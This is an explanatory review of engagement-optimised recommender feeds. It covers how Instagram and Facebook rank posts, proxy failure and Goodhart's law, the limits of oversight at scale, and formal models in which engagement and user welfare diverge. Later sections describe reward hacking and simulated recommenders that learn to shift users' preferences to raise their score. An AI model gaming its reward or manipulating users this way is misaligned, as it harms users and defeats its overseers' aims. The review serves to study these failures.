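# Opaque Recommendation Algorithms on Large Platforms: Specification Gaming, Human Oversight and User Well-Being

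## How feeds are ranked, and what oversight of them means

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the items each user of an online service sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond to them. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X and the home pages of YouTube and TikTok. Shops, music services and news apps also use them. Platforms adopted recommenders because people follow far more than they have time to read. By 2016, before Instagram began ranking its feed, its users were missing 70% of the posts in it, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

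Companies train recommendation algorithms on engagement, meaning the clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares that their servers record, because nobody can measure how much good each post does the people who see it. Critics argue that feeds built this way can raise engagement while lowering well-being. Well-being means how well a person's life goes, and researchers usually measure it through mood, life satisfaction or symptoms of distress. Critics also argue that the systems have become too complex, and handle too much activity, for the companies' own staff to notice or correct the harm. Both claims need evidence, and judging that evidence requires some knowledge of how a feed works.

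### One feed request

The companies keep most of their code private, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs a common design from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. This design matches the one Instagram's engineers described in Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023). Explore is the page where Instagram users discover new posts, and hundreds of millions of people visit it every day.

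When someone opens the page, automated filters have already removed posts that break the platform's rules, but billions remain. Running the best model on all of them would take too long, so the system first gathers a smaller set of candidates. Explore combines posts that are popular locally, posts similar to ones the user has liked, saved or shared, and posts selected by a pair of neural networks called Two Towers. One network turns each user's data into a long list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. Engineers train the pair so that a user's list is close to the lists of posts the user tends to engage with. The system can then find candidates by looking up the posts whose lists are closest to the user's.

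A light ranking model trims the thousands of candidates, and a heavier one examines the best hundred. The light model's training target is the heavy model's output: it predicts which posts the heavy model would put near the top. The heavy model in turn predicts, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will click, like, press "see less" and so on. A formula that Meta calls the value model then adds up these probabilities, each with a weight:

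Score = W(click) × P(click) + W(like) × P(like) − W(see less) × P(see less) + …

The probabilities come from training on past behaviour. The weights reflect how much the company values each response, and a negative weight means the company treats that response as a sign of displeasure.

A hypothetical example shows how much a feed's ranking depends on the weights. Suppose three posts are candidates for the top of one user's feed and the formula has only three terms: a like counts 1, a comment counts 5, and "see less" counts −10.

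| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(see less) | Score, comment = 5 | Score, comment = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's wedding photos | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A video on baking bread | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| A quarrel about immigration | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

When a comment has a weight of 5, the wedding photos come first and the quarrel last. Doubling that weight moves the quarrel to the top, even though the user and the posts are the same and no engineer has written a rule in favour of quarrels. The order changes abruptly, with the quarrel overtaking the bread video once the comment weight passes 5.5 and the wedding photos once it passes about 6.9. Real platforms have used much steeper ratios. Narayanan reports that Facebook at one time gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like.

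Ordering by score alone can give a poor feed, so a final pass adjusts the list. Explore's engineers push down or remove posts that other models have flagged as potentially harmful, and simple rules keep the same author from appearing several times in a row. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform ranks on engagement alone, since the score usually includes penalties for things like low-quality news. The app then displays the list, and the servers record what the user does with it. These records become training data, and Explore's models can retrain every hour. The records cover only the posts the user was shown, so they contain no information about how the user would have responded to others.

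Engineers set the weights less directly than the formula suggests. Explore has hundreds of adjustable settings, and Meta says it searches for good values with Bayesian optimisation, an automated procedure that tests settings on live users. Staff choose one metric to raise and specify how far certain others may fall. The procedure then searches for values within those limits, sometimes for more than a month.

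### Proxies and how they fail

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of what it actually wants. It is convenient because feedback arrives for every post, whereas nobody can trace revenue or a user's lasting contentment back to one ranking decision. But the fit between a proxy and its target can be loose. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, how well the video they had just watched matched their interests. It reports that the company's earlier rules of thumb for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with slightly less than half of the matches the rules identified. Even a video that matches someone's interests may not improve their well-being.

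A loose proxy may work well enough until people start to optimise it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate. Clicks are a fair sign of interest while nobody is trying to maximise them, but by Narayanan's account clickbait thumbnails spread everywhere until the company changed its target to watch time. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, count clickbait among the earliest recognised failures of recommenders. They doubt that the usual remedy is safe, because moving from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

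Specification gaming means meeting the literal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates it with a feed. A company specifies "maximise engagement time", the system learns that divisive and emotionally charged posts hold people longest, and engagement rises while public debate deteriorates. The example explains the concept but doesn't show that feeds have caused this harm, which only evidence from real feeds can establish.

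Reward hacking, a narrower term, is when a trained system exploits a flaw in its reward signal to increase its reward. Suppose a recommender is trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's choices to increase a numerical reward, and earns one point for every video a user watches to the end. It would earn more points by filling the feed with seven-second clips than by finding better videos. Something similar but milder may have happened on TikTok, which treats completion as a strong signal. Clips under 15 seconds continued to dominate the platform after it lifted its limit on length, and Narayanan thinks the completion signal might explain why.

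Researchers define specification gaming and reward hacking in different ways. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) describes specification gaming as a gap between the stated objective and the one the designer intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) ties reward hacking to training and studies gaming after release, a distinction that is hard to apply to a feed that retrains hourly on data from its own users. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds on work by Skalse and colleagues, who separate reward hacking from ordinary misspecification. They call a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true objective, a condition that mathematicians can test by proof.

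For feeds, it also matters whether people or the ranking model exploited the loophole. In the clickbait case, uploaders exploited it through the thumbnails they designed, and the model promoted whatever drew clicks. The claim that a model found a loophole on its own is stronger and needs stronger evidence.

### What it would mean to control a feed

Whether this is a loss of control depends on how control is defined. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set and get goals, which means choosing goals that are plausibly attainable and then reliably attaining them. Outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, do not count.

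The definition requires that people can set goals and replace them when they turn out badly. It also requires a working control loop, in which someone or something repeatedly senses the state of affairs, decides what to do and intervenes. On a platform, sensing means using metrics, user surveys and live tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of the system on real users. Intervening means changing weights, filters or whole models.

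They also need what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough capacity to counter the disturbances they face. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, however good the thermostat. Finally, the goals of the parts must align well enough with the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery firm that pays drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel but measures delivery by barcode scans at the address. A driver can earn the bonus by scanning a parcel there and then keeping it. A company that wants contented customers but trains its ranking model on watch time has created the same kind of problem.

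They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater that could warm a room may leave it cold because its owner has capped it to save fuel. Likewise, a platform's engineers may be able to demote a certain kind of post while its managers refuse because watch time would fall. Inability and refusal look alike from outside, since the feed stays the same in both cases, but they call for different remedies. Better monitoring tools help a company that is unable to fix its feed, but they do little if the company is unwilling to fix it.

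Control also comes in levels. A platform's staff may not know why one user saw one post, yet still keep the feed as a whole aligned with their goals. Control risk is the risk that the people responsible for a system can no longer tell what it is doing, or correct it, well enough to keep it aligned with their goals. Human oversight, meaning people's ability to observe the system, judge its effects and change it, guards against this risk.

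When critics speak of recommenders "escaping oversight", the phrase means that the human capacity for oversight is inadequate to the task, not that the software plots, hides or wants anything. Chin and colleagues make the general point that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

### Why complexity defeats interpretation

In 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank. Engineers set its factors by hand: how close the user was to the poster, how engaging that type of item tended to be, and how old the item was. Anyone who had the formula could work out why a photo ranked above a status update. Learned models later replaced EdgeRank. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters until its predictions fit past behaviour, but it doesn't label what the parameters represent. Narayanan explains this with matrix factorisation, an older technique that can find, from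 viewing records alone, that certain films share some quality and that certain people like it. Nothing in the result indicates that the quality is "funny". Today's models are much larger. Meta (2026) describes hardware and software that let an advertisement-ranking model used on Instagram grow to the order of a trillion parameters.

An explanation of such a model would soon be out of date. Models on Explore are retrained hourly, and Meta's engineers reported at @Scale (2025), a conference on large computing systems, that some components of their late-stage ranking models gain substantially from updates with no delay, while for others a delay of tens of minutes is acceptable.

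The number of models has also grown. Instagram runs more than 1,000, for comments, notifications and tagging suggestions as well as posts, and many are experimental variants that serve part of the traffic. Meta's *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025) acknowledges that the engineers responsible "couldn't stay on top of the growth". Teams kept separate lists of their live models, if they kept any, and quality problems went unnoticed. The engineers responded by building a central registry and adding an alarm for what they call model stability. They also automated launches, which raised the pace from a few a week to more than ten.

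That alarm improves oversight, but only narrowly. It compares the predicted rate of each response with the actual rate and checks how well the predictions separate people who act from people who do not. Teams have used it to find hidden faults. But it tests only the accuracy of predictions, not whether the predicted behavior is good for users, so a model would count as stable even if it predicted perfectly what would keep a sleepless teenager scrolling.

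Narayanan disagrees with part of this account. He argues that feed algorithms are simple to understand in the respects that matter most to the public, which are what engineers train them to do and what data goes in. Secrecy about the details is a separate problem, which companies could end by disclosing them. But he also thinks engineers have very little control over the effects, because these emerge from millions of users and creators reacting to the ranking and to one another. In his simplified simulation, a 10% cut in the chance that users see a post in their feed hardly changed the post's reach, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. The two positions are compatible, because someone can know exactly what an algorithm is trained to do and still be unable to foresee its effects.

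### Why scale defeats supervision

Scale would make oversight difficult even if every model were transparent. Each user gets a different feed, so an editor can't review one front page for everyone. If Explore has 100 million visitors a day, a low reading of Meta's "hundreds of millions", and each sees 20 posts, reviewers would have to check 2 billion placements a day. At ten seconds per placement, one reviewer could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need about 700,000 reviewers for one page of one app. Even a single person's record is too long to read. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves reactions to more than half a million videos.

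Companies supervise large systems by sampling, averaging and testing. A live test on millions of people can detect very small effects, but only on the outcomes someone chose to measure and only during the weeks or months it ran. Most decisions cannot wait for a six-month test, so when users gradually come to dislike an app, staff have no good way to tell which of many changes was responsible. Facebook did run one long test, on notifications, and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Narayanan points out that such tests cannot measure harm to society as a whole, because the people in the control group live in the same society.

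Stray and colleagues identify platform staff as a further bottleneck. Designers deal with problems one at a time, often after they are widespread, and each cycle of user research, new metrics, data collection and training takes months if not years. Designers also tend to the problems that they and their social circles can see first. Stray and colleagues conclude that this approach cannot scale to billions of people in millions of communities.

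### Whose specification?

If specification gaming is a gap between what a designer stated and what the designer intended, then a feed that maximises engagement for a company that intends it to is not an example. The feed does what the company wants and fails only its users. Calling this a loss of control would misplace the fault, since better oversight by the company would make the feed maximise engagement more efficiently.

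Some of what companies publish fits this reading. Meta's account of its 1,000 models says that doubling its computing costs might be worthwhile for a 1% rise in time spent on the app, though probably not for 0.05%. Meta's *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025) tells users that the company is showing them more of what they want to see, and in the next sentence says that the time Americans spend watching videos on Facebook grew by more than 20% in a year. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) says that recommenders usually optimise for engagement, retention or revenue, and not necessarily for user well-being.

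A company's goals are seldom that simple, however. Narayanan treats engagement as a proxy for what the company wants too, since managers want advertising revenue, users happy enough to return, and perhaps some civic good. A feed that increases clicks this month but drives people away next year fails both the company and its users. Stray and colleagues define the alignment problem for recommenders in terms of users, designers and society together, and deny that any single definition of value could suit all of them.

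A user's own wishes can also conflict. Someone may tap on every quarrel but, on reflection, wish to see fewer. That considered wish is the person's reflective preference, while engagement records mostly capture the impulse. A company can therefore regard a feed as under control when a user who opened the app for ten minutes and stayed for an hour would not.

These standpoints are hard to tell apart from outside when things go well, as the survey work on Reels shows. Meta trained a small model on the survey answers and gave its predictions a modest influence on the ranking. Precision in identifying interests rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. In live tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention improved in every use of the model that the company describes. Because satisfaction and engagement both rose, the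 results do not show which Meta would have chosen if one had risen and the other fallen.

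## Formal models of how engagement and welfare come apart

Satisfaction and engagement rose together in Meta's survey work on Reels. Several research groups have built mathematical models to find the conditions under which the two would move in opposite directions. In these models, welfare (or utility) means how much the feed benefits users by their own considered standards, which is narrower than well-being as psychologists measure it. The models simplify people and platforms drastically, but they let researchers state those conditions exactly.

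### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl elsewhere. A platform faces the same problem when it infers what people want from what they do, an inference economists call revealed preference.

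The platform in the model wants to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour, so any harm comes from misreading them rather than from greed. A well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank feeds would make the same mistake if the plug-in learned from the same clicks.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each user consists of two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness. If it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. While it is still interested, the reflective self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever the user would be doing instead. It stays interested after each item with probability q, which they call the content's span.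 Once it loses interest, it gets nothing from further items but still gives up W for each one. The reflective self also looks ahead and opens the app only if it expects to gain from the visit as a whole. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

A session therefore has a part that the user wants, which lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and a part that only impulse sustains. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1−p) extra items. Hence:

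Expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Expected welfare = (v−W)/(1−q) − W × p/(1−p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the user stays away, and session length and welfare are both zero. Otherwise, a rise in p lengthens sessions and lowers welfare if the other quantities stay the same. A rise in q also lengthens sessions, but it raises welfare when items are worth more than the alternative.

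Suppose that each extra item in the unwanted part of the session is worth 0.1 less to the user than stopping, so W = 0.1. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 then increases the average number of extra items from one to nine, and the user's average loss from this part of the session from 0.1 to 0.9.

That calculation agrees with the paper's formula for the second part of a session but omits the first part. A user who faced only losses would never open the app, so the gain from the wanted part must exceed the loss from the unwanted part. Suppose q = 0.9 and v = 0.2. The user wants ten items and gains a net 0.1 from each, or 1 in total.

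| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 0.1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Engagement rises until p reaches 10/11, where welfare is zero. If p goes any higher, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with zero welfare. They compare the sudden exit to heavy users of an app announcing that they are deleting their accounts.

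The platform could also have reached 19 items per session by offering more of what the user wants. If p stays at zero and q rises to about 0.947, sessions again average 19 items, but welfare is 1.9 instead of 0.1.

### When longer sessions are good news

More moreish videos may also be better ones. Suppose the value of each item in the example rises with p, from 0.2 when p is zero towards 0.24 as p approaches 1. Welfare now rises from 1.0 to a peak of 1.1 at p = 0.5 and then declines, while engagement keeps rising until the user quits. A platform that started at a low p would be right to pursue engagement for a while, but it could not tell from average session length when to stop.

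Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, the engaging content is either more moreish or holds users' interest for longer while giving less value per item. A long series of instructional videos fits the second case if a short one would have taught the same thing, and this can happen even when users never act on impulse. The paper also proves that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best welfare available. If the value v were near 0.2 for all content and the moreishness p never exceeded 0.1, the loss in welfare would be at most about 0.02.

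A platform needs other data to find out which situation it is in. It could survey people after sessions of different lengths, since in the worked example longer sessions leave users better off when p is below 0.9 and worse off when it is above 0.9. Counting visitors also helps, because moreish content can lengthen the sessions of those who come while driving others away. Suggested breaks help too, because they give people who were watching only on impulse a chance to leave, while those who still want to watch will carry on.

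*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) builds on this work but models which item a user picks instead of how long the user stays. Each item has enrichment, the value the user really wants from it, and temptation, its pull at the moment of choice. The user chooses among the recommended items and one alternative outside the platform, and picks whichever has the highest weighted mix of the two. Recommending the most enriching items can therefore fail, because the user may not choose them. One of the researchers, for example, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The best strategy considers both an item's enrichment and the chance that the user will choose it, and it may recommend nothing to a student who should be revising for an exam. Anwar and colleagues think their results suit YouTube and Netflix better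 than social feeds, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) reaches a more optimistic result. In its model, too, ranking by engagement can greatly reduce user welfare, but a platform can do much better by showing risky items that might be excellent alongside popular ones. If the platform gives enough weight to the future, this brings both welfare and engagement close to their maximum.

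### Proxies that leave something out

Engagement and welfare can also diverge when users have no inner conflict. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a system's objective. Limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes. In one example, the designer of a feed values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, representing limited user attention and screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy objective includes only revenue and quality of engagement.

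In an invented example, revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system raises the first pair at the expense of the second, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality have reached 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. The proxy score, which counts only revenue and engagement quality, rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. Because the total also rises at first, anyone who judged the proxy by its early results would have approved of it.

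Their main theorem generalises the example. Whatever the starting point, a system that optimises a fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push total value below any level one cares to name. This holds under three conditions:

- The system optimises the proxy completely, without stopping early.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute, or rising costs of improving it, tend to have this effect.
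- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh all the gains. In the example above, diversity and well-being stop at zero, so the damage stops too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two ways to avoid this result. First, if the system can hold every omitted attribute steady, any gain on a suitable proxy is a gain in value. Second, a designer who can replace the proxy at regular intervals can guarantee improvement by choosing, each time, the attributes that matter most in the current state. This works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly the designer reacts. The speed requirement is demanding for a feed that retrains every hour and has effects that staff may take months to detect.

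### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state formally what makes a proxy hackable. They describe a system's behaviour as a policy, a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards of a policy under two reward functions, one of which may be the proxy and the other the true objective. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

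J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable if no such pair exists.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but lower on the true reward. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is safe, because leaving out the kitchen can produce ties but never reverses the order of two choices.

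That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores only 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.9. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include all small adjustments of some policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Allowing only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not solve the problem.

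A feed is like the randomising robot because engineers can show slightly more of one kind of post and slightly less of another. By this standard, watch time would be a safe proxy for welfare only if ranking all possible feeds by watch time gave the same order as ranking them by welfare. The result is less restrictive for a finite list of policies, where there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. A company that chooses among ten candidate rankings in a live test has such a list, but its metric is not guaranteed to be one of the safe proxies.

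Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training would probably never find, so a proxy can be hackable without ever being hacked. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some baseline behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that baseline. For instance, a higher average speed is a good sign of shorter commutes among ordinary drivers, but it may no longer be once a system controls some of the cars to raise that average.

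The two-selves example shows the same pattern. At p = 0.5, longer sessions indicate higher welfare, but a platform that relies on this and raises p to 0.909 reduces welfare from 0.9 to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising departures from the baseline can prevent such losses. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and the training of language models, but not on a recommender.

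### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Even if most behaviour is ambiguous, a company might find one action whose meaning is clear. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried this at Twitter (now X) in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each item and used one trusted signal, called an anchor, to work out how much evidence of value other actions give. Their anchor was the "See less often" button on notifications, which they assumed users never press on a notification they value.

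The simplest form of the inference can be shown with invented percentages. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they do not value and, by assumption, on none of those they do. If they press it on 0.5% of the notifications they open, then a quarter of the opened notifications must be unwanted, so an opened notification has a 75% chance of being valued. The real model is a network of dependencies among more than a dozen actions, fitted to three days of data.

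The method started from a 50% chance that a notification had value to the user, and raised it to 65% if the user clicked the notification, 84% if they followed its link and 93% if they replied. This ordering seems sensible, but it depends heavily on how the researchers drew the network. An earlier version didn't account for people tending to open a notification before pressing "See less often". There, a click implied only a 32% chance of value, so clicking counted as evidence against it.

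The button also doesn't show how often people press it on unwanted notifications. To estimate this, the team compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They describe this step as heuristic and point out that it could mislead if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks for reasons other than value.

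The anchor has another weakness under the two-selves model. People scrolling on impulse may not stop to press a button, and the method would then overrate the items that hold them by impulse. The score for replies is also surprisingly high, given that Milli and colleagues mention that people reply out of anger. They checked whether the results fit their theoretical expectations but left other tests, such as comparing the scores with survey answers, for later work.

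### Functional misalignment

These models each isolate one problem. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, combines several into one explanation of polarisation, distress among teenagers and the failures of online crowds. Functional misalignment is a structural mismatch between what algorithms optimise, which is predictable behaviour, and what people want, need or value. The word "functional" signals that the systems work as designed. Lerman attributes the mismatch to three mechanisms:

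- **Reactive signals.** Fast, emotional responses are more frequent and more consistent than considered ones, so a system trained to predict behaviour mostly learns what triggers them.
- **Feedback loops.** Recommendations influence behaviour, which becomes the data for the next round of training, so small early differences can grow.
- **Collective effects.** When millions of people use such a system, the results include hostility between groups and false impressions of what others believe.

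Lerman bases this account on earlier studies, not on a formal model. The evidence for feedback loops includes MusicLab, a controlled experiment in which participants rated songs by unknown artists, with the songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, different songs succeeded in otherwise identical groups, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its popularity. Because MusicLab did not personalise its rankings, it supports the claim about feedback more directly than any claim about personalised feeds. The argument about eating disorders has more steps and is weaker. In it, an evolved tendency to copy successful people leads to envy, then to clicks, and then to repeated exposure to idealised bodies. Lerman cites some research for each step, but no single study follows the whole sequence, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor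 mental health.

Lerman uses this account to reject three popular remedies. More data about reactive behaviour would not reveal what people value, better predictions could make matters worse, and a fully transparent system that maximised engagement would still be misaligned. The two-selves model supports the point about prediction, since better optimisation of session length can reduce users' welfare to zero. The argument about data holds only for more data of the same kind. Kleinberg and colleagues describe other behavioural data that would help, such as how many people visit and what they do after a break.

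### How well the assumptions fit real platforms

No large platform matches the models exactly, and the differences do not all support the same conclusion. The assumption that a company sees only behaviour is out of date. Meta surveys viewers of Reels, and Stray and colleagues reported in 2021 that most large systems already used human-labelled examples to train software that detects clickbait. Companies also revise their proxies, so the theorem about fixed proxies does not apply directly to them. Facebook, for example, changed several of its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 to take account of "meaningful social interactions", which it meant as a proxy for well-being. But revising a proxy avoids the theorem's result only if the company chooses the right replacement in time, and Stray and colleagues found that Facebook had published no information on whether its change improved anyone's well-being.

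Complete optimisation is unrealistic too. Meta's tuning procedure limits how far other metrics may fall, so optimisation may stop before or well after the damage begins, depending on which metrics have limits.

The assumption of inner conflict has better support. Field experiments have found that the posts people engage with are often not the ones they say they want. But the two-selves model draws all its items from the same pool, whereas a real feed shows its top-ranked items first. The model also assumes that users never change, so it leaves out habits and any effect of the recommender on users' preferences.

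The model is more favourable to platforms than it may appear, because it assumes that users foresee roughly how a session will go and stay away if they expect to be worse off for it. On average, then, nobody can end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. In reality, people who underestimate their own impulses could. In the worked example, someone who kept opening the app at p = 0.95 would watch 19 unwanted items per session, and their welfare would be −0.9.

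The models show that harm is possible, but not how large it is. A proxy is hackable if a bad trade exists, whether or not any company has made it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that value eventually falls, but do not show when or how fast. Kleinberg and colleagues give exact formulas but do not measure p, q or W on any platform, and the results are very sensitive to these values. In the worked example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the user's welfare by 0.05, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by 0.5, which is most of the benefit the user was getting from the app.

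## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

The two-selves model treats users' tastes as fixed, so its platform can raise engagement only by choosing different content. If recommendations also change what people like, a feed can raise its score by changing their tastes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score goes up if its predictions improve, but also if its users become easier to predict. This may happen because individual users' interests shift, or because unpredictable users leave and the remaining audience is more uniform.

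Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself causes. It can be desirable, as with a collision alarm, which is meant to prevent crashes and so changes its own data. In a news feed they regard it as a form of cheating, because the designer wanted better predictions about the existing users, and the accuracy score doesn't show whether the system achieved this or changed the users to make them easier to predict.

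### Next-click and long-horizon rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a small example of when changing a user pays. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but exposure would turn him into a believer. The first conspiracy video scores −100, because Bob judges it by his present tastes. Each later one scores +100, because by then his tastes have changed. Suppose that leaving him alone scores zero. The total from showing him such videos then depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward:

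- Over one step the total is −100, so the system leaves Bob alone.
- Over two steps it is zero, and the system has no reason to prefer either course.
- Over three steps it is +100, and every further step adds another 100.

More generally, if changing a user lowers reward by c once and raises it by g at each later step, the change increases total reward over H steps when (H − 1) × g is greater than c. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for users who can move irreversibly from one set of preferences to another. If the second set yields a higher average reward in the long run, then with a long enough horizon every optimal strategy influences the user.

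A short horizon removes much of this incentive. It also prevents some kinds of influence, since training on single steps cannot discover a strategy that takes twenty. But it ignores long-term harm. Clickbait gets a click today but erodes the user's trust, so a system trained to maximise the next click favours it, while a longer horizon would include the clicks lost later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. No horizon is therefore safe against every kind of influence, and commercial pressure favours longer ones. For example, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest already uses rewards for longer-term engagement and retention.

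### How a training method exposed a hidden incentive

A model that predicts only the next click may still be part of a process that optimises over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a behaviour would raise a system's score but the training method would not lead the system to adopt it. They built very simple tests to find out which training methods keep such incentives hidden.

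In one test, a learner chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A learner trained on its current reward alone should always defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

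Ordinary learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but the learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Selection over several rounds favours learners whose earlier sacrifices have raised their later scores, and a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation tends to coincide with good scores. The second effect could mislead even a simple method without a population. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially prepared starting point.

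They also simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top of a user's feed, users of that type became more interested in similar articles, and their loyalty to the site changed according to how much the article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner than ordinary training, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, it caused more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and less drift below that level.

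Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any sacrifice. In the simple tests it reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level, although small populations with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news feed it had no noticeable effect on the drift. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies become different over time, so that what works in one no longer suits another. Groups of real users would already be different at the start.

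Companies also select among systems, as Meta does when it tunes Explore's settings. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that repeated retraining and tuning might push a feed towards long-term manipulation even if each of its models optimises only short-term metrics. The simulation makes this plausible, but its selection step was unusually powerful. Population-based training copies whole trained models, and Krueger and colleagues point out that this gives it more control over the outcome than Bayesian optimisation, the method Meta uses.

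### A feed that polarises its users first

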